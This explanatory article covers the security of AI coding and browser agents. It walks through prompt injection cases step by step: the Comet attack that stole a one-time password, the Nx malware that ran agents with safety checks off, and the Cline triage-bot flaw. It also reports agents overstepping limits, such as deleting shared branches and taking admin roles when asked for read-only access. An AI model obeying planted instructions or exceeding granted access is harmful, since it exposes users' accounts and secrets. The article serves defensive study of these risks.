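# AI agents that write code, browse the web and use connected tools: their risks, and whether institutions keep pace

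## What an AI agent is and how it acts through tools

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it has finished its task. A chatbot only produces text, which a person must then act on, while an agent can itself run commands on a computer, edit files, open web pages, send email or buy things, using the permissions of the person or company that set it to work.

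Coding agents are the easiest kind to examine, because OpenAI and Anthropic have published fairly detailed accounts of how theirs, Codex and Claude Code, work. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) write in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that coding agents became useful in autumn 2025. They want agents to work unsupervised for long stretches, because an agent that can compile a program, read the error, look up the answer, install whatever is missing and try again saves its user a series of prompts and often gets further than the same model would in a chat. They also label each of these benefits a risk, since the same abilities can work against the user.

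### The agent loop

A good part of any agent is ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the harness and the model take turns in Codex:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains the maker's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on the working folder and on what the agent may do there, and finally the user's request. Labels on the messages mark how much weight each should have, with the maker's instructions above the user's.
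2. The model receives all this as one sequence of tokens (numbers that stand for pieces of text) and produces more tokens. These form either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder".
3. If the model has produced a tool call, the harness executes it. The model itself never touches the computer.
4. The harness adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole, now longer, text back to the model.

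The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times for one request, until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool. Many tools come from other companies, and agents often reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024.

Everything the agent reads accumulates in the same prompt. A model can only take in so much text at once, so when the prompt grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear at this point. A user may therefore still be relying on an instruction like "don't touch the database" after it has dropped out of the prompt.

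A check fits naturally between steps 2 and 3, after the model outputs a request and before the software carries it out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole analysis on this point. It argues that a system should decide whether to allow each action as it comes up, including actions that only read data. Many systems now give the agent a broad credential at the start and trust it from then on.

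### A bug fix, step by step

A developer might ask a coding agent on her laptop to fix a bug that someone reported on her project's public issue page. Claude Code, for example, can run any command that its user could run from the same terminal, and Vyskočil and colleagues point out that such an agent can also find and use the passwords and keys on the machine.

The agent begins by reading the issue. This requires network access and perhaps a credential for the issue tracker, but no permission to change anything. It still carries a risk, because anyone can file an issue on a public project. The issue's text is added to the prompt alongside the developer's request, and if some of it is worded as an instruction, the agent may follow it as though the developer had written it, which is known as prompt injection.

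Next the agent searches the project and edits a file, which requires permission to write in the project folder. The developer can easily undo an ordinary mistake, because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it. But a project folder also holds settings that control other programs, including the agent. Within folders the agent can edit, Codex therefore keeps a few subfolders read-only, including those that hold its own settings and the project's version history, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

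The fix turns out to need a package, a piece of ready-made code from a public collection. Installing it requires network access and means running code that neither the developer nor the agent wrote, with the developer's permissions. Vyskočil and colleagues describe an especially awkward case in which a package that was trustworthy in every earlier version turns malicious in a minor update. Developers also take this risk when they install packages themselves, but an agent can choose, install and first run a package within moments while the developer is doing something else.

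Then the agent runs the tests, which executes the project's code, including the new package, with whatever credentials are available in the environment. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for access that an agent picks up from its environment whether or not the task requires it. Testing a bug fix doesn't require the key to the company's cloud storage, but if the key is there, every command can use it. Test output can also expose secret keys, as in Goel's example of a failed job whose error log contains them. In the agent loop, such a log goes straight back into the prompt.

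If the developer has asked for it, the agent finally sends the change to a shared repository. Claude Code's saved copies can't undo this step because they cover only files on the machine. Anthropic notes that there are no such copies for actions on databases, deployed services and other remote systems.

Small error rates could add up over a job with many steps. In *From Determinism to Delegation*, Alenezi (2026) calculates that if each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% reliability per step, a twenty-step task would succeed about 36% of the time. Alenezi treats this as an optimistic bound, but it may well be too pessimistic for coding, since an agent that sees a failing test can correct itself and try again. The formula fits better where a wrong step can't be undone, as with a deletion or a sent email.

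### Data and commands in one stream

Older software had a version of the prompt injection problem, called SQL injection, which programmers have largely solved. An attacker types a database command into a web form that expects a name, for example, and a poorly written program passes it to a database, which executes it. Programmers prevent this by defining the command in advance, so that the database treats whatever the visitor types as a value and never as an instruction.

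David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, that no such cure is in sight for language models. A database handles commands separately from values, whereas a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. When a recruiter's program asks a model to score a CV, the request and the CV arrive as one text, so a candidate can hide a sentence in the CV that the model mistakes for part of the request.

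Model makers label text by source and train models to respect the labels. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined what happens to these labels inside the model. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input and estimates which label the model has in effect assigned to a piece of text. They trained it on identical passages of web text wrapped in each label in turn, so that it could learn only the effect of the labels. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. The probe gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when the researchers removed every label, and 85% when they relabelled the entire conversation as the user's words.

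So the style of the text, which any outsider can imitate, had the effect that the label was supposed to have. This trace comes from one conversation on one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. In simulated attacks on agents, the success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the confusion measured by the probe increased. Outsiders cannot apply such a probe to closed commercial models.

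Training and screening can still make attacks much harder. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 test the company commissioned, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three of its models with an extra layer of screening, though the testers had tuned the attacks against an older model. A low success rate on one set of attacks does not guarantee that others will fail. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker can directly use every tool the agent has, and to ask whether they could accept the consequences.

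### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of problem, the "confused deputy", long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in the system folder where it kept usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same folder. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

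The code that produced the output was correct when it was written. The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a particular file. A program that someone else tricks into using its authority is called a "confused deputy".

An AI agent with its user's credentials is in the same position as the compiler. The stranger who filed the bug report cannot write to the developer's disk, but the agent can, and its prompt contains the stranger's text. A legitimate user may also borrow the agent's authority. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks a company's agent for everybody's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work, so if it answers, the employee gets around the restriction.

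Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because the customer never had one. Surapani and colleagues propose a similar check for agents. Before each tool call, the system would determine who had delegated the authority for it and where the text that prompted it had come from. The source of the text is harder to establish, because a model blends all its text together and nobody can reliably trace a tool call back to a particular sentence.

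For this reason David C calls language models "inherently confusable", unlike classical deputies, which programmers can repair, and recommends a blunter rule: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own. The rule is sound, but it limits what the agent can do. In the bug fix, an agent that had read the stranger's report would lose the right to run commands on the developer's laptop, so it could not install the package or run the tests.

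### Least privilege, sandboxes and approval steps

Because the model has no reliable boundary of its own, people who deploy agents put limits around it. Each of the usual limits makes the agent less useful.

Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. It matters even when there is no attacker. In a small experiment, Goel gave an agent built on GPT-5.1 a task that required only reading and writing files, but also gave it more powerful tools, including a general command shell. The agent used the shell in four of ten runs. Removing the shell would have been the obvious fix in that experiment, but a coding agent needs one. The rule is also hard to apply to agents more broadly, because someone has to decide in advance what a task will need, while an agent is meant to work out the steps as it goes. Limits loose enough never to get in the agent's way protect very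 little, but if they are too tight, the agent stops halfway.

One way to avoid part of this dilemma is to let the agent use a credential without holding it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys designs in which an intermediary keeps the credentials, checks each request and then performs the operation. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a similar design in the web version of Claude Code. A program outside the agent's environment holds the real key to the code repository, confirms that the agent is sending changes only to the branch the user has chosen, and then attaches the key. The agent cannot leak a key it never holds, but it can still misuse the operations that the intermediary permits.

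A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching other systems. Anthropic stresses that a useful sandbox must restrict both files and network. A misbehaving agent could use an open network to send out any secret file it can read, or use open file access to tamper with the system and escape the sandbox. OpenAI keeps the network off by default in Codex, so a command that needs it, such as a package installation, has to wait for approval. In the cloud version, a setup phase with network access installs the packages the user has specified, then the system removes any secrets and starts the agent offline. This suits jobs whose requirements the user knows beforehand. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a policy for the company's own staff that lets the agent reach expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

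Stronger isolation can make an agent less useful or harder to monitor. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a temporary container on the company's servers, where an agent can do very little damage but has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files. Another product, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the user's real one. Corporate security teams found that their software could not monitor activity inside it. A sandbox may also cover less than users expect. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to the built-in command tool, while tools connected through MCP have to enforce their own limits.

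An approval step makes the agent wait until a person allows an action, which takes up that person's attention. Vyskočil and colleagues observe that confirming every command more or less turns the agent back into a chatbot, and they expect most developers to eventually give in and allow everything. In line with this, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, although they rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the 97% is weak evidence by itself. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. The researchers replaced one request partway through each session with a plainly dangerous command, and the testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

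Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the person with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Even so, the result is too poor to treat a click on "allow" as proof of human oversight. That August, Anthropic made the automated reviewer the default on most Claude Code plans, so the approval step on those plans now often involves no person. It still recommended that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

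### Four sources of harm

Anthropic sorts agent risks into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. Outside attacks can usefully be divided into those that come through instructions and those that come through components, because the two call for different defences.

Instructions planted by an outsider, such as the hidden command in the bug report or text in a web page, email or document, do harm only if the model follows them. A poisoned component, such as a malicious package or a connected tool whose owner has turned hostile, does harm as soon as its code runs, without the model having to follow any instructions. Companies have long checked components by inspecting the code, verifying its signature and refusing unexpected updates, but these checks don't detect planted instructions. Anthropic points out that a connector to a code repository can pass every malware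 check and still deliver a document containing a prompt injection. Tools that run on somebody else's server also escape much of the checking, because their owner can change them after the user has approved them.

Other harm comes from the agent's own error or overreach, without any attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a disposable test copy, from what it calls overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would have allowed. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning abandoned lines of work in a code project, and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. Anthropic reports that another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a role with full administrative control. In Anthropic's experience, better models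 make fewer mistakes but are also more skilled at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A model that pursued some goal of its own would also belong in this category, since neither an outsider nor the user would have wanted the result.

The remaining source is deliberate misuse by the operator, the person or organisation running the agent. An attacker who uses an agent to break into other people's systems instructs it as its operator, so no outsider has tricked the agent. The attacker also controls the sandbox and the approval step, so these don't protect the victim. Protection has to come from the model's refusal to help, monitoring by the company that provides it, the victim's own defences, or the law.

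What scholars call the pacing problem, a general claim about technology, predicts that AI agents will spread faster than law, technical standards and security practice can adapt to them. If this is right, harm from these four sources should keep arriving through gaps that institutions already knew about and had not closed. Otherwise, working safeguards and enforceable rules should be reaching agents before the same failures recur.

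## Browser agents and instructions hidden in web pages

A browser agent is an AI agent that works inside a web browser, where it reads pages, clicks, types and moves from site to site. It usually works in a browser where its user is already logged in to email, shops and work systems. Its makers let it use these accounts because an agent that stopped for a password at every site would save little time. Many of the pages it reads contain text that any stranger could have written.

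### The Comet disclosure

Perplexity, an AI search company, released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, in July 2025. Later that month, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser and was building its own agent, found that Comet passed page text to its model without separating it from the user's request. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe how they demonstrated the consequences.

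A user opens a Reddit post and clicks a button that asks Comet to summarise the page. One of the comments contains instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it, so the user doesn't see them but the model receives them. The agent then follows the instructions without any further action from the user. It reads the user's email address from their Perplexity account page, starts a login that makes Perplexity send a one-time password, and finds that password in Gmail, where the user is already logged in. Finally, it posts the address and password as a reply to the original comment, where the attacker can use them to take over the Perplexity account.

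Browsers have long limited one site's access to another's data. Under the same-origin policy, a script that arrives with a Reddit page can't read a Gmail inbox open in the next tab. A related mechanism, cross-origin resource sharing, lets a site make exceptions for sites it chooses. Chaikin and Sahib call both "effectively useless" against this attack, because they apply to scripts and no script crossed between sites. Comet opened Gmail as the user would have, and the inbox loaded normally in the user's own browser. The password then passed from Gmail to Reddit through the model's prompt, which the same-origin policy doesn't cover.

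This is the same confused deputy problem, with a browser in place of the compiler. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes the problem more generally. Every tool that a browser agent has, whether for fetching pages, reading files or looking through the history, moves data between zones with different levels of trust, and the firm warns that weak controls on those tools open unintended paths.

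Perplexity had a first fix ready two days after Brave's report, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that the hole was closed, and Brave published its account a week later. It then had to add a note that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. Brave had a commercial interest in the finding and staged the attack itself, so the case is evidence of what an attacker could have done and says nothing about harm to real users. Still, Comet doesn't seem to have been unusually careless. In Sahib, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, the later disclosures from Brave count as proof of a weakness across the whole industry, and OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas. (Amazon's lawsuit over Comet is a separate matter, about who answers for an agent's acts.)

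### The lethal trifecta

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, in which an attacker leaves text where a model will later fetch it. Until then, people had mostly pictured an attacker typing into a chat window. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser.

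Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists fourteen products in which he had seen attackers' instructions lead to data theft, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browser agent Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. Each fix protects only one product and doesn't help users who connect tools from several makers to one agent.

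According to Willison, an agent is open to data theft if it can access private data, is exposed to content that an attacker could have written, and can send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and advises people to avoid it entirely.

Comet fails the test. The user's accounts held the private data, the Reddit comment was the untrusted content, and the reply to that comment was the channel for sending the data out.

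Google's coding tool Antigravity also fails, though its way out is less obvious. In a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor, which Willison summarises, a web page that posed as a technical guide contained instructions in type too small to notice. The agent followed them, gathered credentials and code from the user's project, and delivered them by browsing to a malicious site. It needed no tool for sending messages, because a request for a web page can itself carry data. (Text planted in a code repository can start the same chain.)

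An email assistant that reads the inbox and writes drafts but cannot send them is harder to judge. The inbox supplies two of the three ingredients, since it is private and anyone can write to it. The third is a way to send data out, and Willison notes that loading an image or offering the user a link to click can also do this. The assistant's makers would have to block those routes too.

Even then, the assistant could do damage if it had permission to delete messages. When Anthropic tested its own browser agent in 2025, one successful attack was an email that pretended to be from the user's employer and asked for the mailbox to be cleaned up. The agent deleted the user's emails without asking the user. No data left the account, so an agent could pass Willison's trifecta test and still fall for this attack. The test covers data theft, so anyone using it has to consider destructive actions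 separately.

### Measured attack success rates

Anthropic has published an unusually long series of attack success rates for its browser agent, Claude in Chrome. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. It depends heavily on who designs the attacks, how many tries they get and which safeguards are on.

For the August 2025 pilot, which began with 1,000 subscribers, testers ran 123 cases drawn from 29 attack scenarios. They let the agent act without asking for confirmation, which was not the default setting, according to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025). By November, the company was using an adaptive attacker, a program that tries and combines techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic said the November results informed its decision to offer the agent to all Max plan subscribers.

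In 2026 the older evaluation stopped being useful because none of its attacks succeeded against any of three newer models, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports results on a replacement that uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, people companies pay to attack their systems.

| Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
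|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, adaptive attacker | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, professional red-teamers | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (those of November 2025) |
| 2026, professional red-teamers | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| 2026, professional red-teamers | Claude Fable 5 | not reported | 0.3% |

In the two rows for Opus 4.5, its safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on the November test, but the best safeguards from that same month stopped about one in twenty on the harder test. A gap this large probably comes mostly from the attacks, although the tests aren't strictly comparable because Anthropic also changed the model's reasoning setting and the grading. A customer who read "1.4%" in November 2025 as a fixed property of the product would have greatly overestimated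 how well it would resist skilled attackers with new ideas.

Opus 5 seems to resist prompt injection better than Opus 4.5. With no filters, identical attacks succeeded about a fifth as often against Opus 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists resistance to prompt injection as the largest gain in its tests of agent safety. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlights the card's report that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That result calls for caution. The scenarios aren't a random sample of what attackers might try, because nobody can sample attacks that don't exist yet. Even if they were, zero successes in 129 would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

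Tests from outside Anthropic give higher numbers, mostly because they count repeated attempts. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark of strong injection attacks on agents of all kinds. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Rivals of the time, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, had rates as high as 92%. Progress since then has been quick. On a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, The Decoder reports rates of 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described that model as the company's most robust yet on the external benchmark.

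Other models have lagged. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026), a leaderboard from May, shows attack success rates from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In results OpenAI added to GPT-5.6's system card in the summer, the model had a low failure rate when the attack came directly through the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a higher rate when the attack came through tools and outside content, which is the route that matters for a browser agent.

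How often attacks succeed can depend as much on the setting as on the model, so a single figure for a model can hide large differences. VentureBeat reported two results from the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

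### What a 1% rate means

If a browser agent visits 1,000 hostile pages and each has a 1% chance of taking control of it, ten will succeed on average. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds passes 50% at the 69th page and reaches about 99.996% by the 1,000th (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰).

Few people will ever visit 1,000 hostile pages, but a popular product's agents could together open that many in a day. As an example with invented numbers, if a million users' agents each opened 100 pages a day and one page in 100,000 were hostile, they would open 1,000 hostile pages a day. At a 1% hijacking rate, ten agents would be hijacked each day, compared with three at the 0.3% rate measured for Fable 5.

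The expected number of successes assumes only that each page has a 1% chance on average. The 99.996% figure also assumes that attempts are independent, which Gray Swan's results can help check. At a 4.7% success rate per attempt, independent attempts against Opus 4.5 would have succeeded at least once in 38% of cases after ten tries and in 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The gap is even larger for Opus 4.6 on the graphical screen, where independence would make a success nearly certain well before the 200th attempt. The likely explanation is that some targets fail almost at once while others resist however often the attacker tries.

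So the simple formula overstates the danger from an attacker who repeatedly attacks one target, but it can understate the danger to everyone else. Real attackers can discard what fails and reuse what works, rather than picking attacks at random from a test set. Since all users of a product share the same few models, an attack that works on one user will probably work on many. An average success rate of 1% might describe a hundred different attacks, of which 99 never work and one nearly always does, and after a while users will encounter only the one that works. Shared models also make defence easier, because once the maker has recognised that attack, a single update can protect all users.

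Success rates may also be lower in ordinary use, because testers try to write strong attacks, while many hostile pages on the real web may be crude or aimed at another product. Estimating the number of victims from a laboratory rate requires knowing how common hostile pages are and how skilled attackers have become.

### Training and filters

Some defences make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction. Anthropic trains its models on simulated web pages that contain injections and rewards them for refusing to comply. When a new attack succeeds, the company adds it to a library for later training.

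It places two sorts of filter around the model. Probes scan what each tool returns, such as the text of a page or an email, and warn the model if they detect a likely attack. A classifier, a separate program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, then compares what the agent is about to do with what the user asked for and blocks a mismatch. Chaikin and Sahib had recommended a check of this second sort after the Comet test. Such a check does not need to recognise the hidden comment, which could have taken countless forms, because a request to summarise a Reddit page never requires opening Gmail.

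An attacker can try to fool the filters as well. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study by researchers from several AI companies and universities, attackers who adapted to each defence defeated most of the published filters. Willison scorns products that advertise a 95% detection rate, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". Willison (2025) wrote that even the 11.2% in Anthropic's pilot was "still a catastrophic failure rate", though he acknowledged that the company didn't recommend the autonomous mode in which it had measured this.

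His standard suits attacks that a criminal can repeat with little effort until one works, but it is too strict for judging whether a filter is worth having. A filter that stops most attacks spares most of the victims and makes each success take more work. The objection applies to relying on a filter alone when the agent has access to something its user must not lose.

### Designs that limit an injected instruction

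Other defences restrict what can happen if the model is fooled. The best-known research design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools to call and in what order. The other extracts facts from the untrusted pages and emails but can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, labels each piece of data with its source, and checks before every tool call whether a rule allows that data to go there. These labels descend from the capabilities that Hardy proposed for his compiler.

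CaMeL would have greatly limited the Comet attack. The plan for "summarise this page" is to fetch the page, condense it and show the result. No step in that plan opens Gmail, and the model that reads the Reddit comment can't add one. The comment could still corrupt the summary, because CaMeL protects the choice of actions and the flow of data but can't ensure that untrusted text is true.

CaMeL's protections prevent some tasks from working. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That loss may be acceptable for an assistant that handles bank transfers, but it would probably be larger for a general browser agent, because so much of what it does depends on what it finds. If a user asks it to "deal with whatever this email asks for", the plan depends on the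 email, and the agent may not be able to know a site's layout before seeing it. Somebody also has to write the rules about which data may go where, and if the rules are strict, the user will get more requests for approval.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is far easier to apply. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. A task that needs all three requires supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The rule closely resembles Willison's trifecta, but its third property includes changes as well as messages, so it covers the case of the deleted mailbox, which the trifecta misses.

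An agent can comply with the rule and still do harm. For example, one that reads hostile pages and can change things, but has no private data, could fill a public forum with spam. It is also easy to underestimate how many tasks the rule restricts. Booking a flight involves all three properties, because the agent reads airline sites, uses the traveller's payment details and makes a purchase. If the rule is strictly applied, the user has to go back to approving steps by hand, which Anthropic's paid testers did badly. A traveller will probably check one payment more carefully than those testers checked their fiftieth command, so the rule should work best when users have to approve only a few important steps.

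Designs of this kind are still uncommon. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies, mainly about coding agents, and concludes that most defences rely on a model's judgement and deal with one threat at a time. It lists enforceable limits on an agent's authority as an open research problem.

### Whether the problem can be solved or managed

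In December 2025 OpenAI conceded, according to The Decoder, that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI compared it to scams and social engineering, which people on the web have learned to reduce and live with. David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that month, makes a stronger argument because he traces the weakness to how language models process text.

The 2026 results are the best evidence that the problem can be managed. Anthropic's published success rates for browser attacks fell from double-digit percentages to nearly zero in about a year, even as the tests got harder. Its staff checked every attack that still succeeded against the newest models and found only low-severity scenarios. Email and card payments also remain in use despite persistent phishing and fraud, because filters catch most attempts and banks limit or refund many of the losses.

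These positions are closer than they sound, because OpenAI and David C deny that anyone can guarantee safety, and the case for managing the problem doesn't depend on a guarantee. The positions leave open how much damage the remaining attacks would do. The comparison with card fraud is limited here because a bank can reverse a payment, but nobody can recall an inbox that an agent has forwarded to a stranger. Outside researchers have also continued to find ways to attack these agents. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack that began with an instruction hidden in an email and ended with control of the user's accounts on several platforms.

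Makers have responded to the lower rates by giving agents more freedom. The 2025 pilot of Claude in Chrome blocked financial sites and by default asked before purchases and other risky actions. The version that Anthropic released to all paying customers in 2026 works with the user's existing logins and by default approves its own actions when the classifier classifies them as safe. Users can turn off this automatic approval, and company administrators can restrict the agent to approved sites. If the classifier is as good as the tests suggest, this is a reasonable trade for routine work, but it leaves fewer safeguards against attacks that the classifier misses. Under David C's worst-case test, an agent with access to a person's bank and work email would still need tighter limits than that default provides.

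## Coding agents and attacks on the software supply chain

A coding agent reads text written by strangers, as a browser agent does, but it also runs their code. Developers build almost every modern program from outside packages, tools and services, which together make up its software supply chain. JavaScript developers get most of their packages from a public registry called npm, and Python developers use one called PyPI. Anyone can publish a package on either registry, and it can include a script that runs as soon as someone installs it. An attacker who takes over a popular package can therefore run code on thousands of machines within hours. Attackers did this long before coding agents existed.

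Coding agents give attackers more ways in. Many projects now contain files written for agents, with conventions to follow or commands to run at the start of a session. An agent treats these files as instructions, so just opening a stranger's project with an agent can be dangerous. Agents also install packages that nobody specifically asked for, as in the earlier bug fix, and they work where developers keep their keys.

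Jha and colleagues sort coding tools into six levels of autonomy, from 0 (autocomplete) to 5 (agents that start tasks on their own). They see important changes in security at levels 3 and 4. From level 3, the agent runs commands, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine. From level 4, a person reviews only the finished work, and by then a flaw may already have reached systems that other people use.

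### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a tool for building large JavaScript projects, with about six million installations a week. On 26 August 2025 an attacker began publishing malicious versions of it on npm. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) gives the maintainers' account. The project's code is hosted on GitHub, where an automated workflow checked the titles of pull requests, which are changes that outsiders propose. The workflow inserted each title into a command without making it safe, so an outsider could run commands by writing them in a title. The attacker used this flaw to start the project's publishing workflow and steal the token that allowed it to publish on npm.

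The break-in used an injection flaw of the same family as SQL injection and involved no language model, though a model may have written the flaw. Xebia's *GitHub Actions learnings from the recent Nx hack* points out that the vulnerable workflow carried Claude Code's label and that none of the people involved recognised the danger. The team removed the workflow from the main branch soon after learning of the problem, but believed that it couldn't reach any secrets. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) reports that the attacker probably used an outdated branch that still contained the workflow.

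The malicious versions searched each machine for tokens and keys and posted them in a new public repository on the victim's own GitHub account. They also looked for the AI agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If they found one, they started it with its permission checks switched off and prompted it to list files that might hold secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. Kurmi, of the security firm StepSecurity, calls this the first known case of its kind. The usual approval steps offered little protection because the malware was acting as the agent's operator and could choose its settings.

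The agents did not reliably help the attackers. The security firm Wiz collected data on more than a thousand victims, and its *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that about half had at least one of the three agents installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of Gemini's attempts failed because by default it could only look inside the project folder. Other agents had run out of credit or searched only Nx's own files. Overall, the AI search produced data in under a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files it yielded contained fewer than 100 valid secrets. More than 2,000 verified secrets leaked in the first phase of the attack, so the malware's ordinary code must have collected most of them.

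A member of the Nx community reported the problem on the project's issue page about two hours after the first malicious release. npm removed the malicious versions of the main package a little over two hours later, and an Nx owner revoked the compromised account's access an hour after that. Some victims had never installed the malicious version themselves. Nx's extension for the VS Code editor had fetched the latest release in the background to check its version number.

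More than 1,700 users had secrets published. In a second wave, beginning on 28 August, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories belonging to at least 480 accounts. Revoking the tokens sooner could have prevented much of this. On the morning of the 28th, more than a day after GitHub took down the repositories holding the leaked secrets, almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. GitHub revoked most of them over the next two days or so. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and most said they had not known the attack affected them.

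### Cline, February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers set up a different AI agent, based on Claude, to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, its title went straight into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) concedes that this amounted to giving every GitHub user access to a shell.

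The maintainers let the sorter read the code and write on the issue page, but not change the code or publish anything. However, the sorter shared a cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. A cache stores files that automated jobs reuse to save time. An attacker who controlled the sorter could plant files there that the nightly job would later run. That job held credentials meant for publishing test versions, but they could also publish ordinary releases.

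Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw in late December and reported it privately on 1 January. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) lists his further attempts to reach the company, including a message to its chief executive, but none led to a fix. When he tested the attack on his own copy of the project, the agent ran his command every time. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

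Cline then began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The management page it used to check its work showed no active tokens. On 10 February Khan passed on a message from an anonymous sender who claimed to hold credentials that still worked. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all. On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

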